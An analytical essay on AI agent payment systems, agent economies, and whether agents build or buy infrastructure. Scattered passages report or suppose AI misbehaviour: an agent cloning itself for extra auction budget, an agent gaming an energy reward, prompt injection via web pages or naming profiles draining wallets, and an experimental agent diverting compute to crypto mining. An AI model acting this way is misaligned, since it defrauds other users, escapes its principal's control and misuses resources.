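The usual argument for a new payment rail is about the fees on small payments. If an agent calls a data service 1,000 times at one cent per call, the seller has to collect $10.

Stripe's standard American card rate was still 2.9 percent plus 30 cents on 3 November 2026, according to Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026* (2026). If the seller charged a card for each call, the fees would come to about $300. But Stripe would refuse these charges, because its minimum for a card payment from an agent is 50 cents. If the seller made a single $10 charge for all the calls, the fee would be 59 cents. A bank debit would cost 8 cents, at the 0.8 percent rate in NerdWallet's *Stripe Fees*.

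Estimates of the cost of settling each call separately on a blockchain vary with the date and method. Ling and colleagues estimated that 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026 cost $355,583 in network fees, or about $2.60 per 1,000 calls. A second estimate, based on a wider sample of receipts, was about $1 per 1,000. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) used prices from mid-November 2026 and put the cost of plain x402 transfers at 72 cents per 1,000.

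The seller pays only the facilitator's charge, not these network fees. At Coinbase's rate, the charge is at most $1, or nothing if the calls fall within the free monthly allowance.

| How the seller collects $10 | Cost | Share of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 card payments | About $300 | About 3,000% |
| One card payment | $0.59 | 5.9% |
| One bank debit | $0.08 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 blockchain payments, network fee by Ling and colleagues' main estimate | About $2.60 | 26% |
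| 1,000 blockchain payments, network fee in November 2026 | About $0.72 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 blockchain payments, Coinbase's charge to the seller | $0 to $1.00 | Up to 10% |

A single card bill is cheaper than separate blockchain payments at either network price, though by November the difference was only 13 cents. But it becomes cheaper than Coinbase's full charge only after about 420 one-cent calls. If a customer makes only 50 calls, the seller pays at most 5 cents with x402 and about 31 cents with a card.

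Sellers can combine payments on a blockchain too. With Coinbase's batch settlement, a buyer makes a deposit and signs a voucher for each call, and the seller later claims thousands of vouchers in one transaction. At Coinbase's standard charge, the deposit and the claim would cost a fifth of a cent in total. Circle's *Nanopayments* also settles payments in bulk and handles amounts as small as a millionth of a dollar. Most of the saving therefore comes from combining the payments, whichever payment system is used.

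A batched stablecoin payment has much lower fees than a card payment. But the seller may also have to pay to convert stablecoins into money it can use for wages and rent, a cost that *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins in retail payments, counts separately. The buyer also gives up the credit and dispute rights that come with a card. A company that already pays its data supplier by monthly invoice would save little by switching, because the invoice already combines payments.

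*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that, apart from fees, past attempts at very small internet payments also failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each item was worth a few cents, so sellers did better by bundling items into larger purchases. Agents can make such decisions quickly under a policy their principal has set, which makes it more practical to price each call separately. Sellers can still collect the payments together, as electricity companies do when they charge by the kilowatt-hour and bill once a month. Card networks have done something similar for public transport. By Levine's account, Visa has handled more than two billion fares by adding up each day's taps.

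CoinGecko sells cryptocurrency data both by subscription and per request. In February it began charging agents one cent per request through x402, according to The Block's *Stripe adds x402 integration for USDC agent payments on Base*. Agents paying this way don't need an account. But CoinGecko's *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)* calls the service experimental and directs anyone running a production system to a standard subscription.

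New payment systems therefore matter mainly for one-off purchases from strangers, where the seller has no series of charges to combine into one bill. The newsletter This Week in Fintech similarly argues that when agents pay one another, established companies will still profit if the payments can be combined and settled later, and that new systems have an opening only where payments must settle immediately.

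### Buyers without an account

The main objection to this case is that combined billing requires an account, and an account requires a prior relationship and a legal person. Stripe's own documentation says that creating an account, choosing a subscription and entering payment details all require human input and stop agents from finishing tasks alone. An agent comparing 50 unfamiliar data services with one query to each would need 50 accounts to buy 50 cents' worth of data.

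An intermediary can reduce the 50 accounts to one. In Amazon's service, the developer's account gives an agent access to a catalogue of more than 10,000 x402 services, according to AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026). Broner compares the arrangement he wants to a department store, where a shopper pays once for goods from many brands and deals only with the store. Such an intermediary could pay unfamiliar sellers in stablecoins while billing the agent's principal by card.

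This doesn't help an agent that has no principal, or one whose principal won't open an account for it. Such an agent needs its own wallet and sellers who will accept payment from an unidentified buyer. For this agent, x402's advantage is access, and a small difference in fees hardly matters. But it would still pay in a company's stablecoin, usually through a company's facilitator. If it had money to spend, some companies would want its business, as Conway Cloud already does.

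## The case for deciding the design in advance

Wen and Broner disagree about who will own the systems agents use, but both base their forecasts on what agents and companies will find profitable. Other writers object that governments, companies and developers can still decide how closely to connect an economy of agents to the human one, and how much an agent may do without a person's approval. Those decisions will get harder once a lot of business depends on arrangements that nobody planned.

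Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, make this case in the most detail. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

### The sandbox economy

In programming, a "sandbox" is a closed-off space where a program can run without damaging anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They describe such economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional in origin if someone sets it up for a purpose, and emergent if it grows as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Permeability is how easily money and effects pass between the agent economy and the human economy.

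| Origin | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Personal assistants book hotels and buy data for their users with ordinary money | Agents on one platform start swapping computing credits that no outside business accepts |
| Intentional | A city lets the agents that run its delivery vehicles trade charging time under rules it has set | A regulator tests agents in a trial market whose currency is worthless elsewhere |

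An emergent, impermeable sandbox is the least likely case. Tomašev and colleagues say only that some separation might arise naturally if people and agents found it hard to deal with each other. They also concede that an emergent, fully permeable sandbox is hardly a sandbox, since it amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy.

They nevertheless expect this unless somebody intervenes, because no single actor controls permeability. Suppose one bank confines its agents to a closed market while its rivals connect theirs to everything. The bank loses trade, and its caution protects nobody, because the rivals' agents still link the two economies. Every bank might prefer a boundary, but none gains by being the only one to respect it. Events since September 2025 fit this prediction. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Amazon have all been making it easier in 2026 for agents to buy from ordinary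 businesses.

Tomašev and colleagues write that the most serious risk of a permeable economy may be that agents displace human workers and widen inequality. They also expect agents to negotiate constantly for their users, which would multiply any advantage of having a better agent. Another risk is speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed, probably because automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents. In a permeable economy, a similar crash among agents would spread to firms and households.

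One way to contain a crash is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Agents could then trade with each other at any speed, while a sudden collapse in their currency would reach the human economy more slowly.

### An auction with equal budgets

A separate currency would also let the designers decide how much each user starts with. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a scheme from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone bids for resources from an equal budget. In their version, each user receives the same amount of agent currency, and the users' agents bid for shared resources such as computing time, private data or a place at the front of a queue. The result is fair by Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

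In a hypothetical market, three users have 300 credits each, and their agents bid for 300 hours of computing and 150 lookups in a private database. A student wants only computing, and a doctor wants only lookups. A journalist can use both, and values one lookup as much as two hours of computing.

Bidding opens at one credit each for an hour and a lookup. The doctor's and journalist's agents each ask for 300 lookups, together four times the supply, so the price of lookups rises. Prices keep adjusting until demand matches supply, at 1.5 credits an hour and 3 credits a lookup. The student's agent then buys 200 hours, and the doctor's buys 100 lookups. At these prices the journalist gets equal value per credit from hours and lookups, so the journalist's agent buys the remaining 100 hours and 50 lookups.

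None of the three users envies another, because they all had the same budget and faced the same prices, so each could have bought what the others did. The doctor may earn ten times as much as the student, but income doesn't affect their budgets in the auction.

Suppose the student's agent copies itself and registers the copy as a fourth user, which receives another 300 credits. Prices then settle at 2 credits an hour and 4 credits a lookup.

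| User | Purchases with three honest budgets | Purchases after the student registers twice |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 200 hours | 300 hours |
| Doctor | 100 lookups | 75 lookups |
| Journalist | 100 hours and 50 lookups | 75 lookups |

The student now has all 300 hours of computing. The journalist would exchange 75 lookups, which are worth 150 hours to them, for those 300 hours, so the auction fails the envy test.

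Budgets can therefore stay equal when agents are copied only if each budget belongs to a person rather than an agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "proof of personhood", a credential showing that a unique human stands behind an account. Worldcoin issues one after scanning a person's iris, while BrightID relies on a person's connections to people it has already verified. Either could block the student's second registration, but probably couldn't stop the student from paying a friend for the use of their credential. An agent with no person behind it would have no budget to bid with unless somebody lent it one.

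Tomašev and colleagues accept that even if users have equal money, more capable agents may bid more cleverly and get more out of what they buy. They also accept that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to be heard.

If users could freely buy credits with dollars, the doctor could still outbid the student. The designers would therefore have to restrict the exchange to keep the budgets equal, even if they did not fear a crash.

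### Markets built around a mission

Tomašev and colleagues also want to use agent markets for public goals such as slowing climate change. They take the idea of a "mission economy" from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should shape markets around large public aims. A public body would set the goal, and agents would earn currency for work that advanced it. An agent that delivered a useful result would share the credit with the agents whose work it had used, and those agents would do the same. This would give agents a reason to specialise in whatever they did best.

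Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity. The agents that run each building's heating might earn credits for cutting demand at peak hours and spend them on computing. But an agent could cheat by using extra heating while the university measured normal use, so that it had more to cut later. The researchers warn about this kind of problem, in which an agent collects the reward without serving its purpose.

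Tomašev and colleagues cite critics of mission economies who object that governments oversimplify the problem, favour particular industries and damage other goals along the way. They also admit that the approach has yet to produce results in many of the areas where governments have tried or proposed it. They tentatively suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because agents respond more predictably to formal rules and payments. This might be true, but it doesn't address most of the objections, which are about who chooses the goal and how well they choose it.

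A private company could also choose the design. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes an agent economy with a separation of powers, in which different bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. It would run on a blockchain from Ruan's own organisation, the NetX Foundation, which has its own token. Ruan illustrates the design with a cross-border settlement but has not tested it in a working economy. If several organisations offered designs like this, competition for users might determine which one prevailed, and the rules would again depend on what was profitable.

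### Buterin's reply to Wen

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, also wants people to choose the direction, but he worries more about people losing control than about market crashes. Wen announced the Automaton on 17 February 2026, and Buterin replied two days later in a post that began "Bro, this is wrong". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces part of the post.

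He objected to lengthening what he called the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning roughly how far a system can go before a person judges the result and corrects it. An assistant that shows its user each draft has a short feedback distance, while an Automaton could run for months without anyone checking whether its work was useful.

Buterin gave two reasons. He wrote that such agents currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems. Once AI becomes dangerous, he wrote, they would maximise the risk of "an irreversible anti-human outcome", as quoted in Cryptorank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. The *OpenLife* experiment gives the first reason some support, since its agents found almost nothing that anyone would pay for, but no experiment on current agents can settle the second.

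He also disputed the claim that the Automaton is sovereign, because it depends on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This criticism is accurate, but it conflicts with his main one, because that dependence also allows somebody to stop the agent. If Wen ran the Automaton on models that no company could withdraw, its claim to sovereignty would be stronger, but its feedback distance would probably be longer.

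Buterin had argued more broadly in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to the best technologies, so people have to choose them deliberately. In January 2025 he contrasted self-replicating AI with "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning tools that extend what a person can do. He objects to agents that no person directs, but not to agents trading. Ten days before his reply to Wen, he proposed that Ethereum let agents pay one another, post security deposits and resolve disputes, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

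Buterin's setup for his own computer shows more clearly what he wants. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he describes an agent that can read his email and Signal messages and write to him freely, but needs his confirmation before it writes to anyone else. He recommends the same arrangement for wallets, with perhaps $100 a day exempt from confirmation. He wants both the person and the model to approve risky actions because he expects them to make different mistakes. A person may be absent-minded, while a model may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A month earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Is Not Convinced AI Agents Are Ready*, he warned that a profile in Ethereum's naming system could contain text that makes an agent send away all its owner's coins.

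This arrangement would barely slow an agent that buys data at one cent a query, since $100 covers 10,000 queries a day. It would be a nuisance for a company whose agents spend thousands of dollars a day, and the company might respond by raising the limit until people confirmed very little. Buterin's setup also shows how hard it is to be independent. When his local model failed at a difficult programming task, he gave the task to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it on the first attempt.

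Wen argues that building such agents in public is safer than leaving the work to people who would do it in private. He said this in an interview on the day of Buterin's post, though TBPN Digest doesn't present it as a reply. His argument assumes that somebody will build these agents anyway, which is likely enough now that the parts are available.

Openness helps outsiders find faults in the code, but it gives them no power over an Automaton that is already running, and anyone who copies the code can remove its safety rules. Bankless reports that the software executive Nader Dabit offered a different defence, that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments. The article's writer, David Christopher, wants more of these experiments, but in controlled settings, and suggests that Ethereum develop a sandboxed environment for them. This would keep the openness Wen values while giving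 people a way to halt an agent that went wrong. It would also be an intentional sandbox of the kind Tomašev and colleagues recommend, though much smaller than a whole economy.

### Three layers in a payment

A designer can also draw the boundary inside each payment instead of around a market. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) divides a payment into three layers because a language model may respond differently to the same instruction on two occasions, while a payment system has to follow fixed rules and often cannot reverse a mistake. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the note as the authors' own view, not the Fund's.

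1. **Intent and orchestration.** The agent turns a person's goal into a proposed payment. If the person wants the latest book on a subject at the best price, the agent searches, compares sellers and proposes a purchase.
2. **Control and authorisation.** Software checks the proposal against fixed rules, including what the person has authorised, spending limits and sanctions lists. It either approves the payment or sends it back to the agent for revision.
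3. **Settlement.** The payment system carries out the approved instruction without changing or reinterpreting it.

Agents may therefore decide what to buy, when and from whom, while the steps that commit the money remain rule-based. People still exercise judgment by writing the rules. Davidovic and Tourpe acknowledge in a footnote that agents could do some work at the settlement layer, such as checking or reconciling payments. They would still keep agents out, because they think clear accountability and legal certainty are worth some lost efficiency.

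This is the easiest of the proposals to adopt, because companies already sell parts of it and did not have to wait for their rivals to agree. AP2's mandates record what a person has authorised, and Amazon enforces its spending limit outside the language model.

Rule-based settlement offers little protection by itself. A blockchain already executes transfers by fixed rules, whether or not the payment is sensible. Most of the protection comes from the second layer, which an agent with its own keys can largely avoid. The facilitator may still screen the agent's payment and the stablecoin issuer may still block it, but nobody checks whether a person wanted it.

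Rules for single payments can also miss dangers that arise from many payments together. If thousands of agents run on similar models, they may all decide to move money at once. Each payment could pass every check, yet together they could leave banks without enough cash to settle them. Davidovic and Tourpe recognise this risk and add that requiring human approval could make it worse, because a delayed payment may leave somebody else without money they were counting on.

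### Who could enforce a boundary

Tomašev and colleagues mention the possibility of outlawing dealings with unregistered agents. Such a law would have more effect on Visa or a large shop, which have offices and licences to lose, than on an anonymous seller abroad who accepts stablecoins. Davidovic and Tourpe see the same difficulty with emergency shut-offs. These work in automated share trading because regulated firms stand between the programs and the market, but there may be no such firm between the market and agents that operate across many platforms.

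Enforcement therefore depends on the few companies that agents cannot easily avoid, which currently include Circle, the large cloud companies and the leading AI laboratories. Their dominance makes a boundary more practical, but also gives them a great deal of power over everyone else. In December 2026 Buterin argued against letting one supposedly safe laboratory gain a decisive lead and halt its rivals, and called instead for public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. He may be right about the danger of concentrated power, but spreading control among many parties brings back the problem that no single party can enforce a boundary.

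People could also get around a boundary without their agents' help. The doctor could pay the student in dollars to stay out of the next auction, and the auction's software would detect nothing unusual.

These difficulties are smaller in a local market. A university can run an electricity market for agents because it controls the supply and can cut off any agent that ignores the rules. Nobody controls everything that agents might want to buy worldwide. The case for designing in advance is therefore fairly strong for a campus, a city or a single regulated industry, but much weaker for the whole economy of agents. There, the collective-action problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe also hinders the remedy they propose.

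Even an enforceable boundary can be too strict. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. If an agent books a hotel room for a user, for example, the hotel needs ordinary money to pay its staff. A sealed market may still be useful for testing, though agents and their owners could behave differently once real money was at stake.

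A partly open market keeps some benefits of trade, but the controls that slow a crash also delay legitimate business. If the hotel accepts agent currency, it may have to wait for a supervised exchange before it can pay wages, so it will probably charge more or ask for dollars. The protection also weakens as the market grows. If most hotels took most of their bookings through the agent market, a collapse there would leave their rooms empty, even if regulators controlled the exchange carefully.

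## When agents build instead of adopting

An agent that needs a service can buy it from a company or build its own. Businesses face the same choice, and economists have studied it since 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if managers could, in principle, hire outside contractors for every task. He answered that buying has costs beyond the price, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the work. A company does a job itself when that is cheaper than the price plus these other costs.

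Oliver Williamson later added the danger of depending on one supplier. If a factory designs its machines around one firm's parts, it can't easily switch, and the supplier can raise its price when the contract ends. Williamson expected companies to buy standard goods that many suppliers offer, and to make for themselves whatever would tie them to one supplier.

AI agents make software cheaper to write, but they also make suppliers easier to find and compare. More capable agents might therefore build more, buy more, or do both.

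### A rule for building

On cost alone, an agent should build when

F + n·m < n·p

An agent that builds pays F once and then m per use, while one that buys from a supplier pays p per use. Building therefore saves p − m on each use and becomes cheaper overall once the number of uses, n, is greater than F ÷ (p − m).

Suppose a company charges an agent one cent to extract the text from a document. The agent could write its own tool for $20 in model usage and testing, and each document would then cost a tenth of a cent in server time. It would save 0.9 cents per document and recover the $20 after about 2,200 documents. A law office that handles 50 documents a week would take ten months to recover the $20, while a search company that handles 5,000 a day would recover it on the first day.

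The threshold depends mostly on the building cost, F, and the supplier's price, p. If a better model cut the building cost to $2, the threshold would fall to about 220 documents. Cutting the running cost to zero would only lower it to 2,000. At the original building and running costs, the supplier could raise the threshold to 20,000 by cutting its price to a fifth of a cent.

The rule leaves out some costs. If the agent's own tool fails once in 1,000 uses and each failure costs a dollar to fix, m doubles and the threshold rises to 2,500. Buying also has the extra costs Coase described. If opening an account takes $5 of somebody's time, the threshold falls to about 1,700. If the agent can't open an account at all, it has to build the tool or go without, whatever the price.

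Even if agents get better at coding, a supplier can still spread its building cost over many customers, which is its main advantage. With 1,000 customers, a $20 building cost comes to two cents each. Agents could share the cost in the same way by having one of them build for the rest, but that agent would then be a supplier. A tool that an agent writes only for itself isn't infrastructure, because infrastructure is shared by definition.

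### What coding agents choose

Software developers already leave many of these choices to coding agents. A developer may type "add caching" and let the agent decide whether to install an existing product or write the feature from scratch. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) reports how often agents do each.

Amplifying, a research firm, ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four newly started software projects. It made 270 requests three times each, which gave 810 responses per model. The requests covered 20 categories, such as payments, email and databases, and none named a product.

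Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, wrote its own code for 11 percent of its picks. The share was 13.7 percent for Opus 4.6, 20.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 21.4 percent for Fable 5, then the most powerful Claude model on general release. The change was much larger in some categories than in others.

| Category | Custom code, Sonnet 4.5 | Custom code, Opus 4.6 | Custom code, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching (keeping recent results for reuse) | 0% | 33% | 57% |
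| Monitoring and error tracking | 12% | 32% | 42% |
| Forms | 18% | 27% | 48% |
| User sign-in | 52% | 42% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 17% | 34% |
| Feature flags (switches for parts of an app) | 66% | 78% | 71% |

When Amplifying asked for caching in a small Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed installing Redis, a widely used caching program. Fable 5 wrote its own short cache and explained that the project ran as a single process and did not need Redis yet. This seems like good engineering. Both models had plenty of information about Redis in their training data, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the newer model's choice to build.

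OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also often writes custom code. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave the same requests to Codex, running GPT-5.3, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.6. The two agents' most common answer was the same in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those seven it was custom code.

The overall rise in Anthropic's models is probably real, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came within a percentage point of each other on the same requests. The figures for individual categories are much rougher; Fable 5's 57 percent for caching, for example, is 16 picks out of 28. Claude Code itself may also have changed between February, when Amplifying tested the older models, and June, when it tested Opus 4.8.

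These tests show little about how agents respond to prices. Anyone can run Redis for free, so an agent that writes its own cache isn't avoiding a bill. No agent in the tests spent its own money or had to maintain what it wrote. The projects were also new and small, and a simple version is often good enough for those. An agent working inside an established company would find suppliers already in place.

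Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells services to companies that make developer tools, and those companies have more reason to buy if they fear that agents will stop choosing their products. But Amplifying publishes its method, and some of its results reassure these same customers.

### What agents still leave to companies

In payments, for example, Fable 5 chose Stripe in all 21 of its picks. Amplifying's *Tech Directory* shows that three older models together chose Stripe 64 times out of 70 and wrote custom code the other six times. Custom payment code may have become rarer as models improved, but the samples are too small to be sure. Even if Fable 5 wrote it as often as the older models did, there would be about a one in seven chance of seeing none in 21 picks.

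A newer test found the same preference in models from other companies. On 25 July 2026, Ong and Vikati put 60 questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, 2026). All three recommended Stripe in ten out of ten English answers about payments. Ong and Vikati warn that percentages based on ten to 30 answers can be off by 20 to 30 points. Their sample question about text messages also includes the words "what service should i use", which encourages the model to name a company. The test is therefore better evidence about which supplier agents prefer than about whether they would build their own service.

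Stripe provides payment software, but it also has agreements with banks and card networks, which an agent can't produce by writing code. Hosting also takes more than code, because a website needs a machine that the public can reach. For one type of web project, Fable 5 chose the hosting company Vercel in all 15 of its picks. Amplifying later gave the same app request to OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Muse built its own servers, databases and sign-in, but didn't finish making its apps available to the public. Dots published its app through OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare.

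Dots' choice suggests agents may favor whatever their makers sell. In Ong and Vikati's test, Claude Code recommended Anthropic's models in all 60 answers about which language model to build on. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never recommended their own makers in English, but did so in about half their Chinese answers. Ong and Vikati couldn't see the hidden instructions each company gives its agent, so they don't know whether the preference came from those instructions or from training.

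In 53 of its 163 custom builds, about a third, Fable 5 named a specific company's product to replace its own code later. For all 16 caches it built, that product was Redis, usually to be adopted once the app ran on more than one machine.

This looks like the reverse of the rule above, in which heavy use is a reason to build, because F rises with scale. A cache for one machine takes a few dozen lines of code, while a reliable cache shared by many machines is a much bigger job. An agent may therefore build while a project is small, buy as it grows, and consider building again only if it becomes very large.

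Fable 5 also made it easy to switch to an outside service later. In one project, it wrote the error tracking so that a developer could connect one by changing a single line. This reduces the danger that worried Williamson, because a buyer who can replace a supplier in an afternoon is not locked in. Agents may therefore be more willing to buy when code is quick to write.

In one case, Fable 5 built a sign-in system because it couldn't sign up for an existing one. Asked to add user sign-in to a browser app, it explained that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". Supabase is a company that provides databases and sign-in. Fable 5 wrote a substitute that ran in the user's browser and designed it so that Supabase could replace it later. It was only a stopgap, because sign-in that runs entirely in the browser gives little protection against a user who tampers with it.

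This is a small, real example of the obstacle that Wen describes. But the agents chose Stripe, which also requires a person to open an account. They could write the code that connects to Stripe and leave the developer to add the account details. An account requirement seems to lead agents to build only when they can write a tolerable substitute.

### Protocols that agents write for themselves

A communication protocol is closer to infrastructure than a cache or sign-in page built for one app, because it is useful only if several agents share it. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora, a system in which agents write such protocols themselves.

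Agents can talk to each other in ordinary language, but one language model has to write each message and another has to read it. A fixed data format takes much less computation, but somebody has to design one for every kind of task. Agora lets agents begin in ordinary language and move to a fixed format if they expect to repeat the exchange. They negotiate a "protocol document", a plain-text description of the format, and each agent can then write a short program that handles the messages without a language model. If the program fails, the agents go back to ordinary language.

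Agora identifies each protocol document by a hash, a code computed from its text, so no central body has to assign names. Every message includes the hash and a list of places to download the document. An agent can therefore use a protocol that two strangers negotiated and check that nobody has altered the document.

Marro and colleagues demonstrated this with a tour-booking agent that needed weather forecasts from another agent. The two agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and that a reply would contain the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents. Each exchange in ordinary language cost about 2 cents, so the protocol had saved money by the third use. In terms of the make-or-buy rule, F was very small and the running cost was close to zero.

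They then connected 100 agents: 85 personal assistants and 15 that offered services such as taxis, hotels and restaurant meals. The agents ran on models from three companies and could share protocol documents through common databases. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 for a network that used only ordinary language. As the documents spread, agents settled on common protocols for the same tasks. A meal order could pass from an assistant to a restaurant, a delivery service and a traffic service, although no agent had a description of the whole chain.

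People still did much of the work. The researchers designed Agora, which runs on the ordinary web, connected the agents, and told them which address belonged to which service. The fivefold saving is relative to agents that use a language model for every message. Agora also lets agents adopt a suitable format that people have already written, which saves the cost of negotiating a new one.

Agora did less well in a later comparison with protocols that people had written. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested it against Google's A2A, IBM's ACP (unrelated to Stripe's) and ANP. When five agents worked through 1,000 queued requests, the average request took 13.14 seconds with Agora and 9.66 seconds with IBM's ACP. In another test, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes. After recovery, A2A agents found answers at 99 percent of their earlier rate, and Agora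 agents at 81 percent.

Du and colleagues kept the agents and tasks the same across protocols, so their comparison is fairly convincing for routine work. They didn't test rapidly changing networks, where agents often meet unfamiliar services and being free to agree on a new format should help most.

In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) showed language models a few dozen solved problems and told them to design a compact symbolic language for reasoning. The models tried each language on new problems. Software kept the answers that were correct and short, and the models used those to improve the languages over several rounds. With the resulting languages, models generated between a sixth and a third as much text as when they reasoned step by step in ordinary language, with similar accuracy.

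That count leaves out the text a model must read to learn the language, which Pei and colleagues account for separately. The agents also used the languages to solve test questions rather than to trade with strangers. Still, the experiment shows that agents can improve a shared notation through use, without a person editing its symbols or grammar.

Commercial agents mostly use standards that people wrote. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted the A2A protocol and that it is already in commercial use, including by PayPal's agents for merchants. A new protocol has to attract agents that can already reach many partners through A2A. This is less of an obstacle for agents that write formats for particular tasks and exchange them over a common standard, as Agora's agents did over the web.

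Better models should make a protocol cheaper to negotiate, but cheaper models also reduce the cost of talking in ordinary language, so agents won't necessarily write more protocols. If both costs fell by 90%, the weather protocol would still pay for itself on the third use.

### Why an agent would build

An agent may build its own infrastructure because doing so saves money, because it has no access to an existing service, because its principal told it to, or because more resources would help it reach some other goal. Each reason gives companies and principals a different way to change the agent's choice.

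| Reason for building | What might lead the agent to adopt instead |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | A cheaper supplier |
| Blocked access | An account, or a service that needs none |
| A principal's instruction | A different instruction |
| Resources as a means to another goal | Perhaps nothing, if independence is itself useful for the goal |

It is often hard to tell from the result which of these reasons led an agent to build. Fable 5's explanation points to blocked access in the Supabase case, but a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. Amplifying could test this by repeating the request with a working Supabase account already in the project. If the agent still wrote its own sign-in system, lack of access was not the real obstacle.

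In nearly all the examples so far, the agents built things partly because of their instructions. Pei and colleagues told their models to invent languages, and Wen told the Automaton to survive. The agents in Marro and colleagues' network could cut costs by writing protocols, but only because the researchers had built a system that allowed it. A principal can also forbid building. A bank might require its agents to use approved suppliers even if a custom tool would be cheaper, because the bank is responsible for any mistakes.

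The idea that agents would gather resources for other purposes comes from AI safety research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argue that money, computing and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any long-term goal, so agents with very different goals might pursue them. Such an agent might prefer its own servers to a company's cheaper ones, much as a business may pay more to avoid depending on one supplier. But the agent might also avoid depending on the person or business it works for, and no business would want its purchasing software to do that.

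ROME, an experimental agent from researchers linked to Alibaba, diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during its training, although nobody had asked it to. An agent that seeks resources may not need to build anything, since it can rent or misuse what already exists.

Amplifying's tests show no sign that the coding agents were seeking independence. Fable 5 told the developer about the missing account and prepared the code for a company's product. An agent trying to avoid outside control would have little reason to name a replacement for its own work in a third of its builds. But the tasks were short and part of somebody else's project, so the agents had little to gain from independence. An agent that runs for months with its own budget would have more to gain, so the tests are weak evidence of what it would do.

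## Whether agents would create money and institutions of their own

An agent that can write a billing system can also write a simple ledger, which is a list of balances and a rule that nobody may spend more than they have. Turning the ledger into a token on a public blockchain takes little extra work. Clanker, a service for launching tokens, recorded 21,870 new tokens in a single day in February 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*.

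A new token only becomes money if others accept it as payment, and its programmer can't force them to. An agent therefore needs nearly everyone's agreement to issue a currency, although it can write a cache for its own use without anyone's.

### Why anyone accepts a currency

*On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1989) models how an object becomes money. Traders meet in random pairs, and each can carry one item. Suppose a fisher wants cheese, a cheesemaker wants grain and a farmer wants fish. No two of them can swap and both get what they want. But the fisher can trade fish for the farmer's grain, then trade the grain for cheese. The fisher has no use for grain and accepts it only because the cheesemaker will, so the grain serves as money.

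Grain suits this role if it is the cheapest of the three to store, but expectations matter too. The cheesemaker may accept fish, which is expensive to store, if there is a good chance of quickly trading it to the farmer. Traders may even use a worthless token, which is worth accepting only if they expect others to accept it. *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange* (1992) concludes that social convention matters more than the object's properties, although nobody will use something that costs too much to hold.

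*Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) objects that models of this kind treat money only as a medium of exchange, and that government-issued money fits into them awkwardly. A government can create demand for its currency by collecting taxes in it. Agents can't levy taxes, but a large agent marketplace could create demand for its own token in a similar way, by charging its fees in it.

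### When a new token is worth using

A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as the number of users grows. USDC already has this advantage because agents make nearly all their stablecoin payments in it.

Suppose each completed purchase is worth $0.10 to an agent, before payment fees. An existing payment rail charges $0.003, and 95 percent of the sellers the agent meets accept it. On average, the agent gains

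0.95 × ($0.10 − $0.003) = $0.09215

per attempted purchase. A new token with no fee gains it $0.10 times the share of sellers who accept the token. The token is therefore better only if about 92 percent of sellers take it. Abolishing the fee saves the agent less than a third of a cent, while each missed purchase costs it ten cents.

An agent that reasons this way will wait for others to move first, and so will the sellers. But the 92 percent threshold applies only to the sellers this agent deals with, so a group of agents that trade mostly with one another could reach it without persuading any outside sellers.

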